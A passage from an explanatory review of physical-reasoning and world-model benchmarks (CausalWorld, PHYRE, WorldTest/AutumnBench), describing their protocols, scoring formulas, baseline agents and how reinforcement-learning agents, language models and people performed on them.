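Interventions can also happen during training. The tester attaches an "intervention actor", a small program that changes chosen variables. The tester also sets the episodes in which it starts and stops, how often it acts, and when in the episode it acts. Training can then begin with a fixed block and goal and introduce variation gradually.

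### Two ranges for each property

The comparison of the five benchmarks gave the ranges for gravity and floor friction. Ahmed and colleagues also define a range A and a range B for the following properties, among others.

| Property | Range A | Range B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a block's sides | 5.5–7.5 cm | 7.5–9.5 cm |
| Mass of a block | 15–45 g | 45–100 g |
| Block's starting distance from the centre | 0–11 cm | 11–15 cm |
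| Height of the goal in Picking | 8–20 cm | 20–25 cm |
| Mass of each robot link | 15–45 g | 45–100 g |

Testing an agent trained in A with every property drawn from B measures how well it copes with a generally different world. Drawing only the mass from B measures how well it copes with heavier blocks.

The paper and the software disagree in places. For blocks, goals and the floor, the paper assigns darker colours to range A and lighter ones to B, but the code in CausalWorld's *Source code for causal_world.task_generators.base_task* does the reverse. The basic ranges in that code also omit gravity. Individual task generators can override these ranges, so anyone who wants a test that varies "everything" should print the ranges in use and check that they include gravity.

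### The 12 protocols

A protocol fixes which variables a test changes, the range their values come from, and the number of episodes. Ahmed and colleagues define 12 protocols for comparing agents, each with 200 episodes. At the start of every episode, the tester draws new values for the chosen variables and keeps all others at their defaults. "Pose" means position and orientation.

| Protocol | What changes | Range |
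|---|---|---|
| P0 | Nothing | – |
| P1 | Block mass | A |
| P2 | Block mass | B |
| P3 | Block size | A |
| P4 | Block's starting pose | A |
| P5 | Goal pose | A |
| P6 | Starting pose and goal pose | B |
| P7 | Starting pose, goal pose and mass | A |
| P8 | Starting pose, goal pose and mass | B |
| P9 | Starting pose, goal pose, mass and floor friction | B |
| P10 | Everything | A |
| P11 | Everything | B |

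Stacking2 has only 11 protocols, because it lacks the one for block size.

Only P1 to P5 change a single property, and mass is the only property that any of them takes from range B. The standard set therefore cannot be used to test whether larger blocks alone would make an agent trained on small ones fail. The effect of friction has to be inferred by comparing P8 with P9, where the starting pose, goal and mass also change. For a narrower question, a tester can write a new protocol with CausalWorld's `ProtocolGenerator` by giving a pattern that selects variables by name and choosing range A, B or both.

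Range A is familiar only to an agent whose training covered it. An agent that always trained with the same block and the same goal meets something new in every protocol except P0, even those that use range A.

### Measuring how much of the goal is filled

The score, fractional success, is

volume of the goal shape that blocks fill / volume of the goal shape.

If the goal is a 6.5 cm cube and the robot leaves a block of the same size 1.3 cm too far to the left, the block covers 5.2 cm of the goal's 6.5 cm width, so the score is 5.2 / 6.5 = 0.8. If the block is also 1.3 cm too far forward, the score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The software counts a task as solved when the score is above 0.9, which for this cube allows an error of just under 0.65 cm in one direction.

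A block 6.5 cm off scores 0, the same as one on the far side of the arena, so the score does not distinguish a near miss from no attempt. In protocols that move the block or the goal at random, an episode can begin with the block already partly inside the goal. A tester can measure how much credit this gives by scoring a robot that never moves.

CausalWorld's score is a poor measure of whether an agent can turn a block to the required angle. The code compares boxes drawn around the blocks, not the blocks themselves. It stores each box as two opposite corners, so the box is always lined up with the axes of the simulated space. If the robot leaves a cube in the right place but turned by 45 degrees, the box around the cube covers the whole goal and the score is 1, although the cube fills only about 83% of the goal.

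Ahmed and colleagues report the score at the end of each episode, averaged over the 200 episodes, while He and colleagues use a measure called "full integrated fractional success". Figures from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

### The first agents and what defeated them

For the baseline experiments, Ahmed and colleagues trained three widely used learning algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD3, on Pushing, Picking, Pick and Place, and Stacking2. They trained each algorithm under three curricula. In curriculum 0 nothing changed between episodes, in curriculum 1 the goal moved to a new pose in range A every episode, and in curriculum 2 all variables took new values from range A every episode. Five repetitions of each combination gave 180 agents. PPO trained for 100 million steps, and SAC and TD3 for 10 million each.

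None of the agents succeeded when their only reward was for the share of the goal filled, so the researchers added a reward for progress. In Pushing, the agent earned 7.5 points for every centimetre its fingertips moved closer to the block, and 2.5 for every centimetre the block moved closer to the goal. These agents therefore had a fairly detailed hint about how to push.

Given enough training, agents learned the three tasks that involve a single block. In Stacking2 their scores stayed below 0.5, the value for having one of the two blocks in place, because they learned only to push the lower block into position.

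Ahmed and colleagues publish the protocol scores as bar charts without giving the numbers, but they describe the pattern for Pushing. Agents from curriculum 0 coped with new starting positions for the block (P4) but not with new goal positions (P5). The researchers attribute the success in P4 to training, because an agent that is still learning knocks the block all over the arena and so practises from many positions. The goal never moved during that training. Agents from curriculum 1 did about as well on the other protocols and also coped with new goals.

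Curriculum 2 was meant to prepare agents for any change to the environment, but they mostly learned nothing from it, even after 100 million steps. They may have needed more training. Ahmed and colleagues also suggest that no single way of pushing may work for every combination of mass, friction and size when the agent is not told these values.

### Training agents to cope with change

*Exploring CausalWorld* (Wang, 2024) tested whether the order of practice matters, using SAC on the Pushing task. In one experiment the block's weight varied between 15 and 500 grams, up to five times the top of range B, and the agent was not told the weight. The agent did best when it started with a fixed weight and switched to the full range early, before it had mastered the fixed-weight version. This makes it less likely that hidden weight alone caused curriculum 2 to fail, although Wang varied one property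 at a time and Ahmed and colleagues varied all of them.

Wang also reused agents that had already learned to push a standard block. Copying the whole network gave the new agent a head start when the block's size or the goal's position varied, both of which the agent could see. When the hidden weight varied, the copied network did much worse than one trained from scratch. Copying only the actor, the part that chooses actions, did slightly better than training from scratch. Wang attributes the whole network's poor result to the critic, which had learned to estimate future reward for one weight and had nothing in its input to show that those estimates no longer applied.

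All of these agents received the list of numbers. Wang first tried giving agents camera images instead, using several kinds of network, but none of those agents learned the task.

CausalCF, a method by He and colleagues, is meant to give agents a summary of how the world works. It trains a second network on counterfactuals, meaning questions about what would have happened if something had been different. This network receives 30 steps of the robot acting and the starting point of a second attempt with a changed goal, then predicts how that attempt will go. CausalCF adds the network's internal summary, a short vector, to the agent's observations.

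Four versions of a SAC agent were trained on Pushing for up to 7 million steps. The version that practised with a fixed goal filled more than 90% of the goal shape after about 1.5 million steps. With a moving goal, an ordinary agent reached about 80%, while the agents with an added vector matched the fixed-goal agent. The full CausalCF agent, which kept updating its vector as it improved, did at least as well as the other three on 10 of the 12 protocols. All four did worse in range B than in range A.

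When He and colleagues gave the vector learned in Pushing to a new agent learning Picking, that agent filled more than 90% of the goal, compared with about 80% without the vector, and did as well or better on 8 of the 12 protocols. They conclude that the vector captures causal mechanisms that the two tasks share. The results show that the vector is useful, but they would be stronger evidence about its content if another agent had received a vector of the same length that carried no information, because extra inputs can affect training for other reasons.

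He and colleagues also found that all their agents did worse whenever the block's starting pose changed, whereas Ahmed and colleagues' fixed-goal agents coped with this change in P4. The two findings may be compatible, because every other protocol that changes the starting pose also changes something else, and most of them use range B.

Imitation learning, in which a program learns from recorded behaviour rather than its own trial and error, shows a similar drop between the ranges. Wizwand, a site that collects published results, lists seven methods from 2023 on two pages, *Pushing on CAUSALWORLD in-distribution (Space A to Space A)* and *Pushing on CAUSALWORLD (space B)*. All seven trained in range A and earned between 22% and 43% less reward in B. The reward for the best method, OILCA, fell from 580 to 405. BCND ranked fourth in A and last in B, so the ranking in familiar conditions did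 not predict the ranking in new ones. These figures are second-hand and measure total reward, which does not translate into a share of the goal filled.

### How widely researchers use it

Researchers have used CausalWorld both to study causality and to develop new reinforcement-learning methods. Wang names several projects that used or borrowed from it. In one, Causal Curiosity, agents learn to carry out small experiments that reveal properties such as mass. Causal Curiosity was also a model for CausalCF. Another group reused the benchmark's success criterion and reward design for its own manipulation tasks. As of September 2025, the code of Ahmed and colleagues had not changed since November 2022.

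CausalWorld's example scripts rely on an old version of TensorFlow and the original Gym interface, so a new user should expect to convert some code. Wang trained agents with a more recent library, Stable Baselines3, so the benchmark does not depend on the original tools.

### From a lower score to a missing piece of knowledge

The protocol precisely located a weakness in the agents from curriculum 0, which failed on new goals, but that failure may reveal little about their knowledge of physics. They could push a block, and their observations included the goal's position. Because that position had never varied in training, they had no reason to use it. They may have known just as much about sliding blocks as the agents from curriculum 1.

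A drop in score between ranges A and B is harder to interpret, because B is often more difficult as well as unfamiliar. Its blocks are larger and heavier and start further from the centre, and He and colleagues note that some random settings may be impossible to solve. A tester can separate the two causes by training a new agent in range B from the start, as Farebrother and colleagues did with the changed modes of Atari games. If the new agent also scores 0.6, the transferred agent's 0.6 is not evidence of narrow learning.

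Some changes cannot affect an agent because its observations leave out the changed property. An agent that receives the list of numbers, for example, cannot see colour, so a steady score when only the colour changes is not evidence that it has learned to ignore irrelevant features. Testing that with colour changes requires camera images.

Mass is the most interesting case, since an agent can discover it only by pushing. Ahmed and colleagues' agents could not use such a discovery because their two-layer networks had no memory. Each decision depended only on the current observation, so an agent could not recall that the block had barely moved when it pushed a second earlier. Wang also found that adding hidden properties such as weight and friction to the agent's observations could make its performance worse, so even an agent that is given the mass may fail to use it.

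Ahmed and colleagues hoped the benchmark would also help researchers build programs that work out which variables affect which. None of the 12 protocols measures this. An agent could correctly understand the effect of mass and still score 0 because it cannot coordinate three fingers.

None of CausalWorld's standard protocols change a variable in the middle of an episode, but a custom protocol can. A tester could give an agent with memory a light block, make it heavier after five seconds, and record how hard the fingers push afterward. If the agent pushes too weakly at first and then adjusts, it has noticed the change. Running the same test on an agent without memory would show how much of that adjustment comes from reacting to the block's current position.

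## PHYRE: counting the attempts a physics puzzle takes

In PHYRE, an agent places one or two balls and can then only watch, so if the placement fails it has to start the puzzle again. A CausalWorld robot that pushes a block too weakly can push again a moment later. An agent's PHYRE score depends on how many attempts it needs.

### One puzzle

The scene is a two-dimensional box containing balls, bars, sticks and jars. Black and purple objects never move. The others fall, roll and collide under gravity and a little friction. In every puzzle, a green object has to touch a blue or purple one for at least three seconds. The colours mark the goal, so the agent needs no written instructions.

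The agent adds a red ball, and the simulation runs until the puzzle is solved or time runs out. Repeating a failed placement is pointless, because the same action always has the same result.

Small changes in a ball's size or position can decide whether an attempt succeeds. In an example from *Forward Prediction for Physical Reasoning*, a green ball rests on a platform. A small red ball fails to knock it off. A larger one solves the puzzle, but not if the agent places it slightly further left.

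### Tiers, templates and two kinds of test

The benchmark has a one-ball tier, PHYRE-B, and a two-ball tier, PHYRE-2B. A ball's position and radius take three numbers to specify, so an action consists of three numbers in one tier and six in the other. Bakhtin and colleagues designed the puzzles so that random placement would solve one within 10,000 attempts on average in the one-ball tier and within 100,000 in the two-ball tier. (One sentence in their paper calls the one-ball tier harder, but their own measurements show the opposite.)

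Each tier has 25 templates of 100 puzzles each. Puzzles from the same template share a goal and a general design but differ in the size, position and angle of the objects. For example, every puzzle in a template might require knocking a ball off a ledge, with the ledge in a different place each time.

In the within-template test, the agent trains on 80 puzzles from every template and is tested on the other 20. In the cross-template test, it trains on all the puzzles from 20 templates and is tested on puzzles from the remaining five. PHYRE supplies ten standard splits of the puzzles for each test, and researchers average the results.

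### The AUCCESS score

An agent may try each test puzzle up to 100 times. Its score, AUCCESS, is

AUCCESS = Σ w_k · s_k / Σ w_k, with w_k = log(k + 1) − log(k),

where k runs from 1 to 100 and s_k is the share of puzzles the agent has solved within k attempts. The weights shrink as k grows, so early successes count for more. When the weights are added up, all the terms cancel except log(101), which is 4.615 in natural logarithms.

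If an agent solves every puzzle on its second attempt, s₁ is 0 and every later s_k is 1, so the numerator is log(101) − log(2) = 3.922 and the score is 3.922 / 4.615 = 0.85. If it solves every puzzle on its tenth attempt, the score is (4.615 − 2.303) / 4.615 = 0.50. In general, a puzzle solved on attempt n contributes 1 − log(n) / log(101), and an unsolved puzzle contributes 0.

| Attempt on which the agent solves every puzzle | AUCCESS |
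|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.002 |

Halving the number of attempts adds 0.15 to the score, whether from 100 to 50 or from 2 to 1. Papers usually report the score multiplied by 100.

Very different agents can have the same AUCCESS. An agent that solves half the puzzles on the first attempt and never solves the rest also scores 0.50, so it helps to report the share of puzzles solved within ten attempts as well.

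AUCCESS doesn't count attempts made during training. Bakhtin and colleagues trained their strongest agents on 100,000 placements for each of 2,000 puzzles, or about 200 million placements. An agent can therefore score high if it solves new puzzles in few attempts, even if it needed a lot of experience to learn how.

### The first agents

Bakhtin and colleagues tested five agents. The random agent places balls at random. The memorising agent, MEM, tries a fixed set of placements on the training puzzles and ranks them by how many puzzles each one solved. During the test, it works through that list without looking at the scene. DQN looks at the opening image and estimates the chance that a given placement will succeed. Unlike in Atari, it has no later rewards to estimate, because the agent acts only once in each attempt. MEM-O and DQN-O are versions that keep learning during the test. The table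 shows AUCCESS multiplied by 100.

| Agent | One ball, within-template | One ball, cross-template | Two balls, within-template | Two balls, cross-template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.7 | 13.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| MEM | 2.4 | 18.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| MEM-O | – | 22.8 | – | 4.9 |
| DQN | 77.6 | 36.8 | 67.8 | 23.2 |
| DQN-O | – | 56.2 | – | 39.6 |

The dashes mark tests in which learning during the test did not help, so the scores are the same as for MEM and DQN.

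DQN's one-ball score falls from 77.6 on puzzles from familiar templates to 36.8 on puzzles from new ones. An agent that solved every puzzle in the same number of attempts would score 77.6 if it took about three attempts and 36.8 if it took about 18. Within ten attempts, DQN solved 81% of the puzzles from familiar templates but only 35% of those from new ones.

MEM beats random placement on new templates, so some placements work often enough to earn a few points even when an agent ignores the scene. Its score of 2.4 on familiar templates is hard to explain. In that test, MEM is given each puzzle's template and keeps a separate ranking for each template, which ought to help. Bakhtin and colleagues do not explain the result. They also describe the within-template test as easier for every agent except the random one, which is inconsistent with their own table.

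DQN-O's score of 56.2 reflects practice during testing as well as transfer. The 500 test puzzles come from only five templates, and the agent updates its network after finishing each puzzle, so by the later puzzles it has already practised on others of the same design. Melnik and colleagues note that most later papers compare their results with DQN instead, which makes a new method look better than a comparison with DQN-O would.

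The choice of test templates also strongly affects scores. Across the ten standard splits, DQN's one-ball score ranged from 19 to 46 on new templates but only from 76 to 80 on familiar ones. A cross-template score from a single split is therefore weak evidence of an agent's ability.

By December 2023, according to Melnik and colleagues' survey, the best published one-ball scores were 86 within templates and 56 across templates. Only one later group had tried the two-ball tier. It raised the within-template score to 77 but scored only 24 across templates, about the same as DQN.

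### Whether predicting the motion helps

A person might solve a puzzle by imagining how the ball will fall and what it will hit. Bakhtin and colleagues suggested giving agents a similar ability through a forward-prediction model, which estimates how the scene will develop. Two groups then tested whether such a model raises the score.

*Forward Prediction for Physical Reasoning*, by Rohit Girdhar and colleagues, splits the problem between two networks. One predicts the scene second by second after a placement. The other predicts from those images whether the puzzle will be solved. The agent does this for 1,000 random placements and tries the most promising first.

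They first replaced the prediction network with PHYRE's own simulator. With ten seconds of perfectly predicted motion, the agent's within-template score was close to the best possible for 1,000 placements. Learned predictions helped much less, raising the within-template score from 76.7 to 80.0 and leaving the cross-template score almost unchanged (40.7 to 40.3). The gain was largest in crowded scenes and stopped growing after about five seconds of predicted motion, probably because small errors build up.

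More accurate predictions did not always lead to higher scores. Networks that tracked objects predicted the images better than networks that worked directly with pixels, but the pixel networks solved puzzles better. Girdhar and colleagues suggest this is because contact between two objects is easier to detect in an image than to calculate from their positions, sizes and angles.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Learning Mechanisms in Physical Reasoning*, questioned whether agents need to predict motion. They trained a standard image classifier, ViT, to judge from the opening scene alone whether a placement would succeed. They compared it with RPIN, a leading method that predicts how objects will move and is also given each object's location. In separate experiments, they varied the input to a video classifier, TimeSformer.

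| What the agent judges from | Within-template | Cross-template |
|---|---|---|
| ViT: opening scene only | 84.2 | 56.3 |
| RPIN: predicted motion | 85.5 | 50.9 |
| TimeSformer: opening scene only | 73.5 | 46.0 |
| TimeSformer: opening scene and three predicted images, both networks trained together | 75.2 | 46.4 |
| TimeSformer: opening scene and three predicted images, prediction network trained first | 64.9 | 44.3 |
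| TimeSformer: four true images from the simulator | 86.8 | 73.8 |
| TimeSformer: eight true images from the simulator | about 95 | about 95 |

ViT roughly matched RPIN on familiar templates and beat it on new ones. When TimeSformer and its prediction network trained together, the prediction network hardly learned to predict motion, and the agent did about as well as it did with the opening scene alone. Training the prediction network first made its images far more accurate, but the agent solved fewer puzzles. Li and colleagues suggest that this happened because TimeSformer relied on images that still contained errors.

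Despite their different conclusions, both groups found that perfect prediction would solve nearly everything and that learned prediction did not help on new templates. They differ over whether the small gain on familiar templates justifies the added complexity. In the tests with true images, TimeSformer is given eight images, one second apart, that show much of what happens, so it mainly has to recognise a success that is already visible. These results show how useful an accurate forecast would be, but not that any network could learn to produce one.

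PHYRE's puzzles may also be poor training data. *Object-centric Denoising Diffusion Models for Physical Reasoning* (2025) reports that PHYRE scenes were challenging for its model of object motion, especially because they cover only a limited range of interactions.

ViT's success makes a high PHYRE score harder to interpret as a sign of a world model. Maps of the placements that ViT rated highly closely matched the real solutions, so it had learned something true about the puzzles. But judging whether a placement works doesn't require predicting where every object will end up, so ViT's score does not show whether it could predict where a grey ball would land. *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (2026) similarly argues that PHYRE and related benchmarks measure behaviour without explaining how a model organises physical information.

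An agent could also get a near-perfect score by running PHYRE's simulator internally. Bakhtin and colleagues consider both this and hand-written rules specific to PHYRE to be against the spirit of the benchmark. A language model that can write and run code might build its own simulator, so a tester should decide beforehand whether to allow that.

### What a new template tests

Xue, Pinto and colleagues object in *Phy-Q as a Measure for Physical Reasoning Intelligence* (2021) that PHYRE's cross-template test may require physical rules that never came up in training. If an agent trains on puzzles about knocking things over and is then tested on rolling a ball down a slope, a low score may reflect the choice of templates more than the agent's reasoning. The wide spread of DQN's scores across the ten splits is consistent with this.

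They also argue that PHYRE rewards precision. Someone who knows what has to happen may still need several attempts to place the ball precisely enough, so a failure could come from poor reasoning or poor aim.

The Phy-Q benchmark uses the video game *Angry Birds*, in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. It has 75 templates grouped into 15 scenarios, such as rolling, bouncing and toppling a structure. One general rule solves every template in a scenario. An agent trains on some of a scenario's templates and is tested on others, so the rule it needs has always come up in training. A trajectory planner helps with aiming. Human volunteers needed 1.86 attempts per puzzle on average.

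The agents still did badly. Learning agents passed about 33% of new puzzles from familiar templates when given a list of objects and 24% when given images, while the best hand-written programs passed about 15%. On new templates that needed the same rule, the learning agents passed only 9% to 14%, and the best hand-written programs passed nearly twice as many. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the average human scores 100, the best program scored 14. Missing rules are therefore unlikely to be the only cause of poor transfer in PHYRE.

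The objection also depends on Xue and colleagues using "rule" to mean a tactic, such as rolling a round object into a target. The laws of motion are the same in every PHYRE template, and TimeSformer's score of about 95 with true images shows that knowing the motion is enough for new templates too. Phy-Q is the fairer test of whether an agent can reuse a tactic it has practised. PHYRE's cross-template test is better for testing whether an agent's knowledge of how objects fall and collide is general enough to suggest a tactic it has not practised. However, PHYRE's paper gives no human scores for comparison.

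### Language models on PHYRE

In *DeepPHY*, Xu, Bu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models, all of which accept images and text, on 1,000 one-ball puzzles. The models had no training on the puzzles. Because such models are bad at giving exact coordinates, they chose one of 25 grid squares and one of five ball sizes for each attempt. They had ten attempts at each puzzle.

OpenAI's o3 did best, solving 23.1% of the puzzles, compared with 7.6% for random choices. Some models did worse than random, including Claude 4.0 Sonnet with 2.5%. No model solved more than 4% on its first attempt. Asking the models to predict what would happen before they acted lowered most of their scores, including o3's, but raised Claude 4.0 Sonnet's to 12.9%. The researchers conclude that the models can describe physical events but cannot use that knowledge to control them.

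The grid may cause some of the failures. Neighbouring positions are about 51 cells apart in PHYRE's 256-cell-wide image, while Bakhtin and colleagues guarantee only that each puzzle has a solution that still works when shifted by half a cell. Some puzzles may therefore have no solution among the 125 available placements.

Two studies changed the set-up. Xu, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *ICPRL*, used a finer grid and trained small models on PHYRE. Memery and Subr (2026), in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, changed the feedback models receive after a failed attempt. The table shows the share of one-ball puzzles that models solved within ten attempts.

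| Study | Available placements | Model | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPHY | 125 | Random choices | 7.6% |
| DeepPHY | 125 | o3 | 23.1% |
| ICPRL | 512 | Random choices | 10.8% |
| ICPRL | 512 | o3 | 30.8% |
| ICPRL | 512 | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained on PHYRE and I-PHYRE | 39.5% |
| Memery and Subr | 192 | Qwen-3.6-27B, feedback as images | 13.2% |
| Memery and Subr | 192 | Qwen-3.6-27B, feedback as event labels | 22.7% |

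These percentages are not AUCCESS scores, and ranking models across studies is unsafe because the studies use different grids. o3, for example, scored higher in ICPRL than in DeepPHY. All the models in the table are weaker than the best models of late 2026.

The trained model in ICPRL has two parts. One suggests placements, and the other, which the researchers call a world model, estimates how likely each is to succeed. Adding the world model raised the score from 34.5% to 39.5%. When o3 estimated the success of its own suggestions in the same way, its score fell from 30.8% to 25.6%, so the benefit came from training a predictor for this task. The world model also writes a description of the predicted outcome, but the search for a placement uses only the estimated probability, which is much more like ViT's judgement of the opening scene than a simulation of the ball's path.

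The researchers also tested their models on four physics games outside the training data, and regard the results as evidence of general physical intuition. Their best result in a pool game was 71%, but random shots solved 48% of those puzzles. Another reason for caution about the pool game is that in DeepPHY, GPT-4o-mini solved every puzzle there by repeating a hard, direct shot that happened to work. In Kinetix, where the agent controls motors and thrusters, the smaller model scored 19.5%, slightly below random play.

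Memery and Subr found that some of the difficulty lies in understanding why an attempt failed. Their method searches for small programs that detect events, such as bounces, in the simulator's records. After a failed attempt, the model receives a list of these events instead of images. The lists improved the average score of all five models they tested. But the programs read the simulator's exact records, which PHYRE normally hides, and even the best model failed on more than three-quarters of the puzzles.

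### Puzzles with several actions or hidden properties

In I-PHYRE, the agent removes blocks at chosen moments so that red balls fall out of the scene. Its 40 puzzles include springs and rigid sticks. In DeepPHY, o3 solved 81.7% of them within ten attempts, while random choices solved 62.5%. On PHYRE, o3 solved only 23.1%, but it still beat random choices by about 15 percentage points, compared with about 19 on I-PHYRE. The best system in ICPRL, which had trained on I-PHYRE, solved 93.3% of the I-PHYRE puzzles.

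DeepPHY also requires the agent to submit its whole list of timed removals before the simulation starts. The agent must plan a sequence but cannot react to what it sees, so this version shares PHYRE's main limitation. To measure reactions, a test would have to let the agent choose each removal while the objects are moving.

I-PHYRE adds actions, while *PhyDEX* (Vo, Hanyu and colleagues, 2026) adds properties that an agent cannot easily see. A robot arm has to throw objects to a target, which requires reasoning about their mass, centre of mass and friction. All the robot-control models tested succeeded in less than 3% of attempts overall. Giving the models the true physical properties greatly improved their throws of uniform objects to a single stationary target, so poor knowledge of those properties was part of the problem. PHYRE would not have revealed this, because an agent there can tell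 a ball's mass from its size.

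## Testing what an agent learned without prescribing how it answers

A network can score well on PHYRE by judging whether a ball placement will work, even if it cannot predict where the other objects will land. A tester has to ask several kinds of question to find out what else an agent knows about a world. Warrier and colleagues' WorldTest protocol lets an agent explore a world without reward, then gives it a challenge based on that world.

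### Why reward answers only one question

Warrier and colleagues describe a cook who knows the kitchen well and can estimate when the food in a covered pot will be done, plan the steps of several recipes, and cope when someone moves the knives to another drawer. A reward for every finished meal would not distinguish this cook from one who had memorised a single recipe.

They also think next-frame prediction, another common test of world models, is too narrow. A program might generate an accurate video of a cook at work but be unable to turn it into a recipe.

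Warrier and colleagues propose environment-level queries, which are questions whose answers depend on the whole environment, including parts that do not show up in the observed episodes. Their two general examples are whether a certain state can be reached and what an intervention would do. Suppose an agent plays CartPole by keeping the cart near the middle of the track. If one version of the game had a bumper at each end of the track and another did not, recordings of this agent would look the same in both. Whether the cart can bounce back from the end is an environment-level query, and an agent that predicted every recorded frame correctly could still get it wrong.

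### A WorldTest run in six steps

1. The tester tells the agent what kind of challenge will follow, for example that it will have to notice a change in the rules.
2. The agent explores the original environment, with no reward and no goal except to understand it.
3. During exploration, the agent can reset the environment to its starting state and try something else.
4. The agent decides when it has learned enough and asks to move on to the test.
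5. The tester applies a function, τ, that turns the explored environment into a challenge environment with an explicit objective.
6. The agent acts in the challenge environment, and the tester scores what it does there.

The function τ also takes task parameters ξ. In a change-detection challenge, τ adds a changed rule to the original world, and ξ includes the moment when the change takes effect. The agent knows the type of challenge from the start but not the parameters, so it can explore with the challenge in mind without being able to practice the answer in advance. Since the tester scores only actions, a person, a language model and a hand-written program can all take the same test.

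### Exploring without reward in URLB

Earlier benchmarks also let agents explore without reward. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) uses three simulated robots: a two-legged walker, a four-legged one and an arm with a three-fingered gripper. The agent first practises for up to 2 million steps without any reward from the environment. Instead, it rewards itself, for example for reaching situations that it predicted badly or for visiting as many different positions as possible. It then trains for another 100,000 steps with reward on one of four tasks for its robot, such as running or reaching a particular corner. The score is the agent's return as a share of what a standard agent earns after 2 million steps of training with reward.

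In 2021 the best of eight methods reached 40% to 70%. In half of the 18 comparisons, longer practice didn't help or made the result worse. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported near-optimal results for agents that see only images. It also found that a critic trained on the agent's own rewards did not transfer easily to a new task, much like the critics that Wang reused in CausalWorld.

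After exploration in URLB, the agent keeps learning by trial and error from a new reward, while the robot's body and the physics stay the same. The score therefore measures how quickly the agent picks up a task. An agent that had learned to balance would get a head start on running, even if it could not answer a question about how the robot would fall. In WorldTest, the agent gets no such training period, and the test may hide part of the world or change one of its rules.

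### AutumnBench's 43 worlds and 129 tasks

AutumnBench applies WorldTest to 43 grid worlds. The grids are at most 25 by 25 cells, most often 16 by 16, and each world has at most five types of object. In 17 of the worlds, the same action in the same state can have different results. Some worlds resemble board games or Atari games, while others imitate plant growth or sandcastle building.

Warrier and colleagues wrote the worlds in Autumn, a small programming language whose rules pair a condition with an effect. In one of them, the agent moves a grey probe around a 5 by 5 grid to find treasure. A blue bar at the top gives a noisy reading of the distance to the nearest treasure, and clicking the right cell reveals the treasure. The agent sees only the colours of the cells, so the treasure's position is hidden state.

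In every world, the agent can press one of four arrow keys, click a cell or wait one step. Each world has three tasks, for a total of 129.

| Task | What the agent faces | What τ alters | What the agent hands in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked-frame prediction | A recording of play in the same world, with part of the grid hidden near the end | What the agent can see | One of six possible contents for the hidden part of the last frame |
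| Change detection | The same world, until one rule changes | The rules | The step at which the rule changed |
| Planning | The same world, with a target pattern for part of the grid and no resets | The goal | A series of actions that produces the pattern |

These tasks correspond to the cook's three abilities. Planning is closest to URLB because the rules stay the same and only the goal is new.

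The agent scores 1 for choosing correctly in masked-frame prediction or completing the pattern in planning, and 0 otherwise. Guessing among the six options would give an average of about 0.17.

### Scoring a late answer

Some of the worlds involve chance, so change detection requires a definition of when a change has happened. Warrier and colleagues define the change time t\* as the first step at which the observations would have been impossible under the old rules. If an object normally moves left or right at random, a move upward counts as a change, but ten moves to the left in a row do not, even though they are unlikely.

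An answer earns full marks if it names the step of the change or the one before it. An earlier answer earns nothing. For a later answer t,

score = 1.377 × f − 1.178, where f = 1 / (1 − (t / t\*) × e^(−t / t\*)).

Suppose the rule changes at step 10 and the agent answers 20. Then t / t\* is 2 and 2 × e^(−2) is 0.271, so f is 1 / 0.729, or 1.371. The score is 1.377 × 1.371 − 1.178 = 0.71.

| Answer, for a change at step 10 | Score |
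|---|---|
| 8 | 0 |
| 9 or 10 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.20 |

The formula penalizes early answers much more than late ones. An answer two steps early scores zero, while one five steps late loses about a tenth of the points. The score for a late answer never falls below about 0.2, so an agent can collect points by waiting as long as possible, provided the rule has changed by then.

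### People against models

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online. Each person solved five problems of the same type, so 20 people attempted each problem. The researchers also tested five reasoning models from 2025, which received the grid as rows of colour names, and later added Claude Opus 4.6. Each model attempted each problem once.

People scored 90.2% and did better than the original five models on all three types of task. The table gives the models' scores in per cent. The last row shows an agent that acts at random, with up to 1,000 steps for each planning task.

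| Agent | Overall | Change detection | Masked-frame prediction | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9 | 19.8 | 44.2 | 55.8 |
| o3 | 27.5 | 22.2 | 27.9 | 32.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6 | 9.5 | 30.2 | 34.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9 | 20.3 | 25.6 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4 | 11.6 | 25.6 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.7 | 7.7 | 19.5 | 20.9 |
| Random play | – | – | 16.7 | 39.9 |

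In 12 of the 43 worlds, none of the six models earned a point on any task. Among the original five models, scores rose with model cost in 25 worlds but not in the other 18.

For each problem, Warrier and colleagues set the human baseline at the 80th percentile of 20 people's scores. On a problem scored 0 or 1, the baseline is therefore 1 if about five or more of the 20 succeed, so the 90% human figure does not mean that a typical person solved 90% of the problems. They chose this percentile because online participants vary greatly in effort, and they wanted the baseline to represent an average person who was paying attention.

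The models were not scored the same way. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem has an expected score of 0.3 on a single run. If it had 20 runs and received the 80th percentile of its results, it would score 1 about three times out of four. Some of the gap between people and models therefore comes from the scoring method, and measuring how much would require running the models repeatedly.

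### Resets and waiting

People and models explored differently. Resetting and waiting each made up about 12.5% of the distinct actions people took, but together they made up less than 7% for each of the original models. People reset at least once in every world, while Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds.

People also tended to repeat their earlier actions after a reset. Warrier and colleagues compared the actions just before a reset with those just after it, measuring how much of one sequence reappeared in the same order in the other. The average overlap was 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models. Someone who repeats a series of moves with one small difference can see what that difference does. The researchers think people were testing hypotheses this way, but they note that their data cannot establish that resets caused the better scores.

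In a world with a single blue cell, Claude 4 Sonnet pressed the arrow keys and concluded that the left key moved the cell right and the other three moved it left. Its notes on the exploration phase do not record any waiting. In the test recording, the cell moved while the player did nothing. Waiting for a few steps during exploration would have shown that the cell moves by itself and that the keys might not affect it.

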